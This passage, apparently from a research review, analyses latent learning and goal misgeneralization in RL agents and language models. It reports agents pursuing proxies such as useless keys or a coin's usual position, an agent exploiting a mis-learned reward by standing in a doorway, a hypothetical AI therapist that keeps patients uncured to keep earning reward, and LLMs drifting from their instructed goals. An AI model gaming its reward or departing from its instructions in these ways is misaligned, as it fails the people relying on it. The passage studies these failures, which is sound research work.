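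So the weights held the information in a form that the model could use only to answer the question it had trained on. Using information in context is a more general skill, which the model practised on many codebooks. The mazes gave the reinforcement-learning agent similar practice. If it passed a cube while looking for a pyramid and the next instruction was "cube", remembering where the cube was would save time. The reward for arriving would therefore train it to use its recent experience in ways the earlier instruction had not required.

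The weights don't always fail this way. On a set of facts about categories, ordinary models could answer many of the reversed questions when similar things had similar properties. For example, a model that has learned that an eagle is a bird can guess that it has wings. An agent could similarly guess where a sphere is in a maze if spheres were usually near a certain kind of room. A fair test should therefore place the objects so that the position of one can't be predicted from the positions of the others.

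### Giving the agent its old experience back

If the agent can use experience in context, putting old experience back into its context should help. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by giving the agent past episodes, including at least one that contained what it needed for the current task. They call this oracle retrieval because the researchers choose the useful episode for the agent. In most experiments, they also included irrelevant episodes.

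With retrieval, the model encoded the missing symbols very well. Both kinds of maze agent also got significantly better at reaching objects that had never been targets, but they still did much worse than with familiar targets. In a related experiment on reversed facts, retrieving irrelevant material did not help, so the benefit does not come from the longer input.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the mazes remain difficult because the agent has to turn a memory into a long series of moves, whereas in the code task it only has to look up a symbol. Some details of the method probably made the mazes harder still. The reinforcement-learning agent received memories as an earlier version of its network had stored them, although the network had since changed. The imitation agent's context was limited, so the researchers cut off the ends of long episodes. They also had to give this agent episodes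 that began at or near its current position, which suggests that it was partly following an old route rather than planning a new one.

The agent also needed suitable training to learn to use its memories. When the researchers trained an agent with only one target per episode, it still reached familiar targets but failed on the never-used ones, even with the right memories. Training on 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also made the agent much worse.

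A failure without retrieval is therefore weak evidence about a complete system that has a searchable memory, notes or a long context. Conversely, if the assessor picks out the right memory for the agent, a success shows what the agent can do with that memory, but not whether it would find the memory by itself.

### Training on relabelled experience

Designers can also solve the problem during training. A goal-conditioned agent receives the goal as one of its inputs, as the maze agents did, so its value estimates depend on the goal as well as on the state and action. After each step, the training process moves the estimate Q(s, a, g) towards

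R(g) + γQ(s′, a′, g)

where R(g) is 1 if the step achieved goal g and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the simulated rat's goal is to reach the food tray. It walks from the levers to the middle of the box and then to the far corner, where the lamp comes on. Time then runs out, and the rat has received no reward. If all its estimates start at zero, they stay at zero, and it learns nothing from the episode.

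Relabelling stores the episode a second time with the goal changed to "lamp on". The same walk now counts as a success, and its last step earns a reward of 1. Each replay passes some of this value one step further back along the path, just as the value of eating a pellet spread back to the lever. After a few replays, the rat, which was never asked to turn on the lamp, will know how to do so from anywhere along the path.

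Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the best-known version, hindsight experience replay, in 2017. In one of their tests, an agent had to turn a row of zeros and ones into a requested pattern by flipping one digit at a time, and it got no useful feedback until the whole row matched. An ordinary learner could solve rows of up to 13 digits, while the same learner with relabelling could solve rows of up to 50.

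This would probably close much of the gap in the mazes, because each time the agent passed the red sphere, it could learn from that part of the episode how to reach it. Lampinen and colleagues discuss related methods, such as rehearsing routes to other possible goals while the agent is still learning a maze. These methods take extra computation during training, and someone has to guess in advance which goals will matter, whereas with retrieval that decision can wait until a goal is given.

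For an agent trained this way, lighting the lamp is a rewarded outcome. The designer's task never rewarded it, but the training process did in the relabelled episode, and it also rewarded every other state that served as a substitute goal. An assessor would need to see how the training process reused its stored episodes to find this out, because the designer's description of the task would not show it.

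The designer can still test such an agent on an unrewarded outcome by excluding the lamp from relabelling and asking for it afterwards. If goals are positions on a grid, the agent may well succeed by generalising from nearby squares that it did train on. It would then have reached an outcome that training never reinforced, but it would have done so because the goal input specified that outcome. Relabelling gives no particular reason to expect the agent to go there without being asked.

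### A claim about language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report the same phenomenon in language models. They trained models on mathematics problems in two phases, first without rewards and then with rewards for correct answers, and compared them with models rewarded throughout. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics tests.

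| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded phase | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded phase, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards, and every model that went through both phases finished slightly ahead. Xiong and colleagues also trained two models to operate websites and phone apps. The smaller one improved a great deal without rewards, choosing the right type of action 67.3% of the time on one test, up from 38.3%. The larger one improved by only 2 points on that test and got slightly worse on some other tests.

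The advantage of the two-phase models is too small to rely on. The Llama 3B model that went through both phases did worse than the comparison model on three of the six tests. Its average was 0.4 points higher largely because it got two more questions right on each of two short competition papers, with 30 and 40 questions. Xiong and colleagues also report each model's best average during training, and they don't say whether the two-phase models trained for longer in total. Longer training would have given those models more chances to reach a high average.

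The large gains in the unrewarded phase need a different explanation. In the method Xiong and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer is given an advantage, which measures how much better its reward was than the group's average. The advantage plays the same role as G − V(s) in the policy-gradient formula. In the unrewarded phase, they set it to 1 for every answer, so training still made everything the model wrote more likely, as if every answer had been better than expected.

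On average, this should push the model in no direction at all. Suppose a single weight controls whether the model gives answer A, which it does 80% of the time, or answer B. For a standard policy, writing A moves the weight by 0.2 and writing B moves it by −0.8, so the average change is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

The model improved anyway, so something else in the procedure must have helped. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that such training can't make a model worse, but the proof assumes that wherever the model has moved away from a fixed reference model, it has moved towards better answers. The reference is usually the model as it was before training. In that case, the two are identical at the start, and the paper's formula for the ideal update leaves the model unchanged.

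One possible cause is answer length. The method divides each answer's influence equally among its tokens (word fragments), so a token in a 100-token answer counts four times as much as one in a 400-token answer. With the advantage fixed at 1, this favours shorter answers. A model that tends to ramble or run out of space could score higher just by writing less. It might also start to use a format that the scoring program can read more consistently. The Llama 8B model started at 23.0% on a set of school-level problems and reached 64.4% without rewards. Meta, the model's developer, had reported more than 80% on the same problems with a different prompt, so the model could evidently solve many of them before this training. Comparing the length and format of its answers before and after training would help to test these explanations.

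Even if the gains have some more interesting cause, they aren't latent learning in Tolman's sense. His rats learned about a maze while it was of little use to them, and showed what they had learned only once there was food. The language models practised mathematics problems and got better at them before any reward arrived. The experiment also contained nothing like the food that Spence and Lippitt's sated rats walked past, or the sphere that the maze agents were never sent to find. A test for latent learning would need training problems that included a detail irrelevant to the answers, such as which of several characters owned a boat, and a later task that depended on that detail.

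## Checking whether a means has become an end

Training gave the agents in Lampinen's mazes no reason to visit an object that was never a target. But training does give an agent a reason to produce outcomes that lead to reward, such as a pellet landing in the tray. If an agent ever comes to pursue an outcome for its own sake that earned no reward itself, it will most likely be one of these, because the agent has produced it many times and reward has usually followed.

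The same history makes the evidence hard to interpret, because an agent that has produced an outcome many times may keep doing so out of habit.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. In one of their games, Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests by walking over them. Opening a chest requires a key and uses it up. The agent earns a reward for opening a chest but none for picking up a key.

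The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so an agent that hurried to every key it saw would do well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of the keys it was carrying, shown in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving chests unopened.

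If the agent's goal were to own keys and it interpreted the display correctly, it would have no reason to chase the pictures, because it already had the keys they showed. Chasing the pictures looks more like a learned tendency to approach anything shaped like a key.

Collecting the useless keys also took little time. With a discount rate of 0.99, a ten-step detour lowers the value of opening a chest only slightly, from 1 to about 0.9. Apart from the episodes it lost to the pictures, the agent did not have to give up chests to get keys, so we don't know whether it would have.

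Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Under standard training, agents misgeneralized when fewer than about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys. Rarer examples might not be enough partly because they have so little effect on the average score. Suppose the score in each maze is between 0 and 1, and 1% of mazes have surplus keys. However badly the agent does in those mazes, its average score falls by at most 0.01. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may never correct the behaviour.

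They had more success when they trained the agent on mazes where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. When they calculated that score exactly, their most flexible version of the method largely prevented the problem, even if only one in 100,000 of the mazes the method started from had surplus keys. But when the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training at this game. The agent rarely did well in mazes with few chests, so its attempts gave a poor estimate of the best possible score there.

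### A coin, a corner and a wall

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in simpler games. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. This happened much less often when the coin was placed at random in 2% of training levels. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Another agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

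Most of these are not examples of a means becoming an end. Like the red object in Turner's example, the corner and the colour yellow accompanied the reward but did not help the agent get it. The keys are different because the agent had to collect them to earn its reward.

The CoinRun agent has two parts that train together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the expected return, V(s) in the policy-gradient formula. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. To test whether the actor pursued the same outcome, the researchers built levels in which it could pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor continued through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

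An assessor therefore can't tell what a policy pursues from its critic alone. The result also weakens the case that the actor was pursuing an outcome at all. A rule such as "keep moving right and dodge whatever is in the way" would explain its behaviour even if it wasn't trying to reach any particular place. Such a simple rule is less plausible for the maze agent, which needed different moves to reach the corner of each new maze.

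### How credit reaches a key

Reward can strengthen key-collecting even though keys earn none, just as it strengthened the simulated rat's lever presses. If the agent opens a chest soon after picking up a key, and the return is higher than the critic predicted, the update makes the agent more likely to pick up a key in that situation.

A surplus key has no such effect, because there is no chest left for it to open. In a maze with surplus keys, collecting them all delays the reward, so the update would tend to discourage it. With enough of these mazes in training, a network could learn to collect keys only while it still needs them. But Langosco's training mazes never contained a surplus key, so reward did not favour "collect keys while there are chests to open" over "collect keys".

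Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn the substitute because it is simpler than the intended goal or because they encounter it more often. In Keys and Chests, an agent needs a key to open a chest, so it practices reaching keys even in episodes where it never reaches a chest.

### Mistaking value for reward

An intermediate outcome can also become rewarding by accident. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how this happens when designers learn a reward function from people's choices. Usually, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program looks for a reward function that would explain their preferences.

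Suppose the agent opens no chests in either of two clips, but ends the first beside a key and the second far from anything useful. A sensible person will prefer the first clip because the agent is closer to opening a chest. But the standard method assumes that people judge only what has already happened in the clip, so it treats being beside a key as good in itself.

This confuses the reward of a state with its value, which includes the chests the agent can expect to open later. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1. Leaving aside changes of scale,

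learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

If people choose in this forward-looking way and compare only single steps, then with enough data the standard method provably learns the value function, up to a constant. This is complete confusion of means with ends (β = 1). Longer clips produce a mixture.

Their main example has three states, which we can picture as a waiting room, a doorway and a vault. The waiting room earns 0, the doorway earns −1, and the vault earns a large reward, say 100. At each step in the waiting room, the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the doorway. It can then either stay there or enter the vault, which always sends it back to the waiting room. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns −1 + 100 = 99, so the agent gets

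99 / 102 ≈ 0.97 per step

This is the best it can do. Standing in the doorway earns −1 per step, which is the worst.

Now suppose the learned reward function gives the doorway 1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there. Standing in the doorway scores 1 per step, and a full round scores only

(1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.99 per step

An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stand in the doorway forever. The learned reward was wrong by only 2 points, while the vault is worth 100. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to this result if the vault is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

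Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. One agent that trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Designers who write reward functions by hand can make the same mistake. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received reward for getting closer to its destination, and learned to ride around it in circles. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist whose learned reward function favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. The therapist might never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and it would receive no more reward.

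In all these cases, the mistake is in the reward function. Even if its designers never meant to reward ladders, the agent on the ladder was pursuing something that earned reward, so it had not acquired an unrewarded aim.

A critic also mixes reward and value, since it stores a single number for being in a state with a key. But further training in mazes with surplus keys would correct this by lowering the critic's estimate for useless keys, and the agent would probably stop collecting them. A mistaken reward function, however, would keep rewarding the doorway for as long as training continued.

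### Whether the agent pursued anything unrewarded

One might object that Keys and Chests shows nothing about unrewarded outcomes. Training repeatedly strengthened key-collecting, and the agent kept doing it, as the law of effect predicts.

The objection is right that training reinforced key-collecting, but it did so only because collecting keys led to opening chests. The reward function gave nothing for having a key. If the agent came to value keys as an end, whether or not there were chests to open, it would have an aim that was never in the reward function, even though reinforcement had produced it. Every aim learned in training has a training history, so refusing to count such aims would settle the question by definition.

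However, the objection shows that the experiment doesn't establish such an aim. The agent may have approached keys out of habit, or it may have sought them as a means, wrongly expecting each one to open a chest, as every key could in training. It may also have sought them as an end.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon in a way that covers all three. By its definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. This is a reasonable way to identify dangerous behaviour, since fetching a useless key wastes the same amount of time whatever the reason, but it doesn't help us decide whether a means has become an end.

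### Tests that separate a habit from an end

An experimenter could make the keys useless, penalize the agent for collecting them, or offer a new way to get them. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the agent understands the change.

| Why the agent collects keys | There are no chests | Extra keys cost chests | There are no chests, and a new switch supplies keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Collects them | Collects them at any price | Ignores the switch |
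| As a means to chests | Leaves them | Leaves the extra keys | Ignores the switch |
| As an end | Collects them | Collects them if the price is low enough | Uses the switch |

**Making the means useless.** This test resembles contingency degradation, except that it breaks the link between the key and the chest, not between the action and the key. It can rule out that the agent wants keys as a means, but only if the agent knows there is nothing to open. To check this, the experimenter could include some training mazes with no keys or chests, only an exit that earns a small reward. Once the agent goes straight to the exit in those mazes, the experimenter can add keys and see whether it makes a detour.

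Shah and colleagues came close to running this test in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It gets nothing for collecting a shield, but if it has one when a monster attacks, both the monster and the shield disappear. Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples.

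Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Agents trained on shorter episodes could observe that there were no monsters, but they had almost no experience of what to do in that situation. They may have been pursuing shields as an end, or they may never have learned that shields are useless without monsters. They also pursued apples, so if shields were an end for them, apples were too.

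One test is to make the agent give up something it pursues in order to collect extra keys. Chests are a better choice than reward, because an agent that doesn't pursue reward may not respond to losing it. Suppose an agent collects 90% of the extra keys when it loses nothing by doing so, 50% when it loses one chest for every two keys, and 10% when it loses one chest for every key. It appears to be weighing keys against chests, which a habit does not do. If it collects 90% in all three cases, it may be acting from habit or may not have detected the loss.

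Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows why it matters what an agent must give up to keep pursuing a means. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and its means of finding the order was to follow an expert that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and lost more and more reward, though it could observe the losses. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still or moving at random. This looks like a habit, but an agent that cared about staying with its partner and not about reward would have behaved the same way.

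**Offering a new route** to the key is the best test for separating a habit from an end. A habit of walking to visible keys gives an agent no reason to press a switch it has never used to get a key. If an agent has learned what the switch does and presses it at the first opportunity, in a maze without chests, it is probably acting to get the key.

The agent must learn what the switch does without any training that reinforces pressing it. For example, it could watch the switch operate by itself and remember what happened. Langosco's networks have no memory, so they couldn't take this test. A failure would also be ambiguous, because many agents are bad at using knowledge in new ways. As a control, the experimenter could add a second switch that supplies an open chest along with its reward. If an agent uses this switch but not the one that supplies keys, it can use a new method to get something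 it wants, so it is less likely to want keys as an end.

### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a version of the first test on GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small language model from OpenAI. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

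In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without the key.

These figures are consistent with a mild attraction to keys, but part of the effect may have other causes. The model picks up a key just by entering its square, so it may have collected some by accident. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same path when there was no key, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 67.3% and 50% is due to the key. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have suggested to the model that keys were relevant.

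The researchers prompted the model and did not train it on this task, so reward for reaching the goal can't have turned keys into an end. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. One could test this by giving the key an unrelated name, such as "brush", and explaining that brushes open doors. If they are right, the model should pursue a useless brush less than a useless key.

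Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in an older language model, Gopher. They showed it ten arithmetic problems in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. When they asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" In all ten examples, asking questions was a means of getting the answer. Gopher may just have been imitating the format of the examples, so there is little reason to think it had come to value asking questions.

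Arghal and colleagues also examined what the model represented internally by training probes, small classifiers that predict something about a situation from a network's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified what was in a given square about 70% of the time. Its predictions of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, but it was worse at locating walls. A simpler, linear probe was 39.1% accurate on grids where the best probe was 75.7% accurate.

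Many of the model's mistakes made sense given this blurred map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the probe reconstructed. Some of these moves would be right by chance, because the model has only four possible moves and more than one is often good. Still, if an agent may have misjudged where its goal is, a wrong turn is weak evidence that it isn't pursuing that goal.

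After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy at reading the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The second probe was better at predicting sequences of five or more moves before the reasoning, but it got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

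The model may not use this information in the form the probes read. When the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, its choice of moves changed only if they did this in all layers at once.

The probing experiments used grids with a single goal and no key, so they don't show how the model represents a useless key. The next step would be to run the same probe on the grids with keys. If the probe often labelled the key's square as the goal, but not the squares of other unusual objects, the model might be representing the key as a place to reach.

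### Giving up a temporary goal

Language models can also receive an instrumental goal in their instructions and later fail to give it up. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The model then had to notice that the fund had reached this size, start buying low-emission stocks, and sell the high-emission ones it already held.

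The drift score for purchases compared the model's choices with those from a run in which it had pursued low emissions from the start. If the model put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in that run, but only 60% after pursuing profit, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measured the model's failure to sell old stocks.

Longer periods of pursuing profit led to more drift, but the four models differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps.

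The models usually drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, switched its purchases almost entirely to low-emission stocks, but kept more of its old stocks after longer profit phases. This looks more like inertia than valuing profit as an end, because we would expect a model that valued profit in that way to keep buying profitable stocks with new money.

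Arike and colleagues also investigated the causes of drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less in nearly every case. They then kept the other messages from that phase but replaced the model's own responses with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random strings, apparently because the models copied them instead of managing the fund. The strings contained no profit-seeking to copy, so this drift can't have come from valuing profit. The researchers treat the result as only suggestive, since most of the correlations with drift in the original experiment were not statistically significant.

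*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2025 models and swapped the goals, so that low emissions came first and profit second. Most of the models switched at the right time and drifted little afterwards, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini manage the fund for a 32-step emissions phase and ten more steps, and handed its record to a newer model. Only GPT-5.1 consistently went back to fully pursuing profit within ten steps. The others generally put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. They had never pursued low emissions in this fund, so their own practice can't have turned the temporary goal into an end.

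Unclear instructions may explain part of the drift. In a related experiment, newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted from a profit goal under pressure. GPT-5 mini often failed to pursue profit fully when its instructions did not mention the stocks it already held. It consistently pursued profit fully when the instructions stated that its budget included those stocks.

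## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour and inside the network

Two people can watch an agent collect useless keys and disagree about whether collecting them is its goal. Several research groups have tried to settle such disagreements with measurements. Some calculate how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, while others look for the goal in the agent's internal activity.

### Comparing explanations of a walk

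Suppose an agent in an open room can move in four directions. It takes ten steps to the right and arrives at an object. One explanation is that it seeks the object and gets each step right with probability 0.9. The chance of all ten steps is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the agent moves at random, the chance is

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one in a million. The chance that an explanation gives to the observed behaviour is its likelihood. Seeking the object explains this walk about 370,000 times better than random movement does.

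But an agent that goes right with probability 0.9 at each step would also take these ten steps with probability 0.35. Watching the agent repeat the walk a thousand times would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict every repeat equally well.

To distinguish the two hypotheses, the experimenter has to move the object. Suppose it is now ten steps above the starting point, and the agent walks straight up to it. The hypothesis that the agent seeks the object still has a likelihood of 0.35. The rule "always go right" gives the other three directions a combined probability of only 0.1, or about 0.033 each, so its likelihood falls to about two in a quadrillion.

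### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this kind of comparison to judge whether something is an agent at all. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by what it believes and wants. Physics explains a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a network that plays Go well, a mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

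In their formal version, a device is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, and an agent is something that we describe by what it optimises. The calculation has four steps:

1. List some possible goals. For each one, work out the best action in every situation and calculate the likelihood of the observed actions, averaging over all possible error rates.
2. Average the results over the goals to get the agent likelihood.
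3. Average over a list of devices in the same way to get the device likelihood.
4. Treat agent and device as equally probable beforehand, which gives

probability of an agent = agent likelihood / (agent likelihood + device likelihood)

One experiment compared two explanations of how a system moved around a grid: it was an agent, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals, or it was a device that chose each move using only its previous move and whatever was in the square ahead. When the system went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more likely. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times more likely. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because hardly any simple reactive rule would have got it there.

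We can apply the same formulas to the ten-step walk. Averaging over error rates gives 1/11, or about 0.09, for the correct goal. If the other three objects are all behind the agent, averaging over four goals gives about 0.023. The device likelihood is about 0.0035, so the probability of an agent is

0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.87

This figure seems too high, since "always go right" explains the walk just as well. It is high because the method spreads its prior probability for reactive rules over more than 100 trillion of them, most of which don't go right, but its prior probability for goals over only four. An observer who considered "always go right" especially plausible would get a lower figure. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition relative because the answer depends on what the observer assumes.

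### How much a goal helps to predict

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it has a particular goal.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because an agent can pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, the method uses the most random policy that achieves that level, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. It then picks the level that best fits the agent's actual behaviour and compares that fit with the fit of random choice.

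In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or the right, equally often. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the direction of the cheese, and its average accuracy, measured in natural logarithms, is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random prediction scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's behaviour equally well.

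A mouse that always goes right would score 0 here, since it finds the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. The measure can distinguish a goal from a simple action tendency only if the situations vary enough for the two to produce different behaviour.

When the goal is unknown, the method searches for the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour, which can give a false impression of the agent's actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for crossing a grid to a rewarded region, and widened the region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of moving now reached the region, so reaching it was weaker evidence of goal-directedness. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares,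 so a narrower goal described its path better than the real one. An assessor who knew only the scores might conclude that the agent was pursuing those squares specifically.

The measure also doesn't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate event, the score for the intermediate event is at least as high as the score for the outcome. If a rat's lever presses affect what it eats only by putting pellets in the tray, its score for filling the tray will be at least as high as its score for eating. A high score for the tray is therefore no evidence that the rat values a full tray for its own sake. An experimenter would still have to break the link between filling the tray and eating to find that out.

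Calculating these scores requires running many policies in the agent's environment, which may be impractical for large systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute. It is based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that each reward few states. The paper tests the measure in small artificial environments.

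### Allowing for ability

A system may fail to reach an outcome because it can't, and not because it doesn't want to. Arghal and colleagues make this point about behavioural tests in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for it by comparing a model with what it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

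Researchers gave language models simulated blocks and asked them, for example, to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task.

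Suppose a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill would let it reach 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their small shortfall might have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before continuing. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the decline.

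The scores reflected more than skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Testing newer models would fix that, but the method would still measure only how hard a model works towards a goal in its instructions. A model that stops measuring early may be careless, or developers may have trained it to finish quickly and keep its answers short. In the second case, it would be pursuing another goal quite effectively, and the score would not show this.

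### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfect records of a system's behaviour may not reveal what it would do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), under assumptions that make prediction easier. They assume that the system has an internal model of the world, always picks the action that this model rates highest, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. They also assume that the observers know what the system is trying to maximise.

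In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and tries to cure as many patients as it can. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI might have either of two internal models, which predict these cure rates:

| Treatment | Training patients, both models | Patients on the drug, first model | Patients on the drug, second model |
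|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happened in training, including how often each treatment worked at each level of blood pressure. But an AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment B, while an AI with the second would give them A. The doctors therefore can't predict from the AI's past choices which treatment it would give the new patients.

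Bellot and colleagues also show that observers can't rule out any action if the system knows only that something has changed, and not how. The same is true if the system has adopted a goal of its own and nobody knows how that goal relates to the one in training. Observing the system in more environments narrows the possibilities. An experimenter can also give the AI a patient on the drug and see what it does, and every test in the previous sections takes this approach. Bellot and colleagues' results therefore matter most for conditions that nobody can safely try.

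Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a different problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. We can always describe a goal in finer detail, and past behaviour will fit many of the descriptions. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general or anything yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a way of modelling a system fits it.

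Experiments can separate some of these descriptions. Putting a yellow block in the maze would help to tell whether the mouse pursues cheese or anything yellow, just as a choice between a yellow gem and a red line did for one of Langosco's agents. A claim about a goal is testable if it is stated with the alternative it excludes ("cheese rather than yellow things"), even if finer distinctions remain open.

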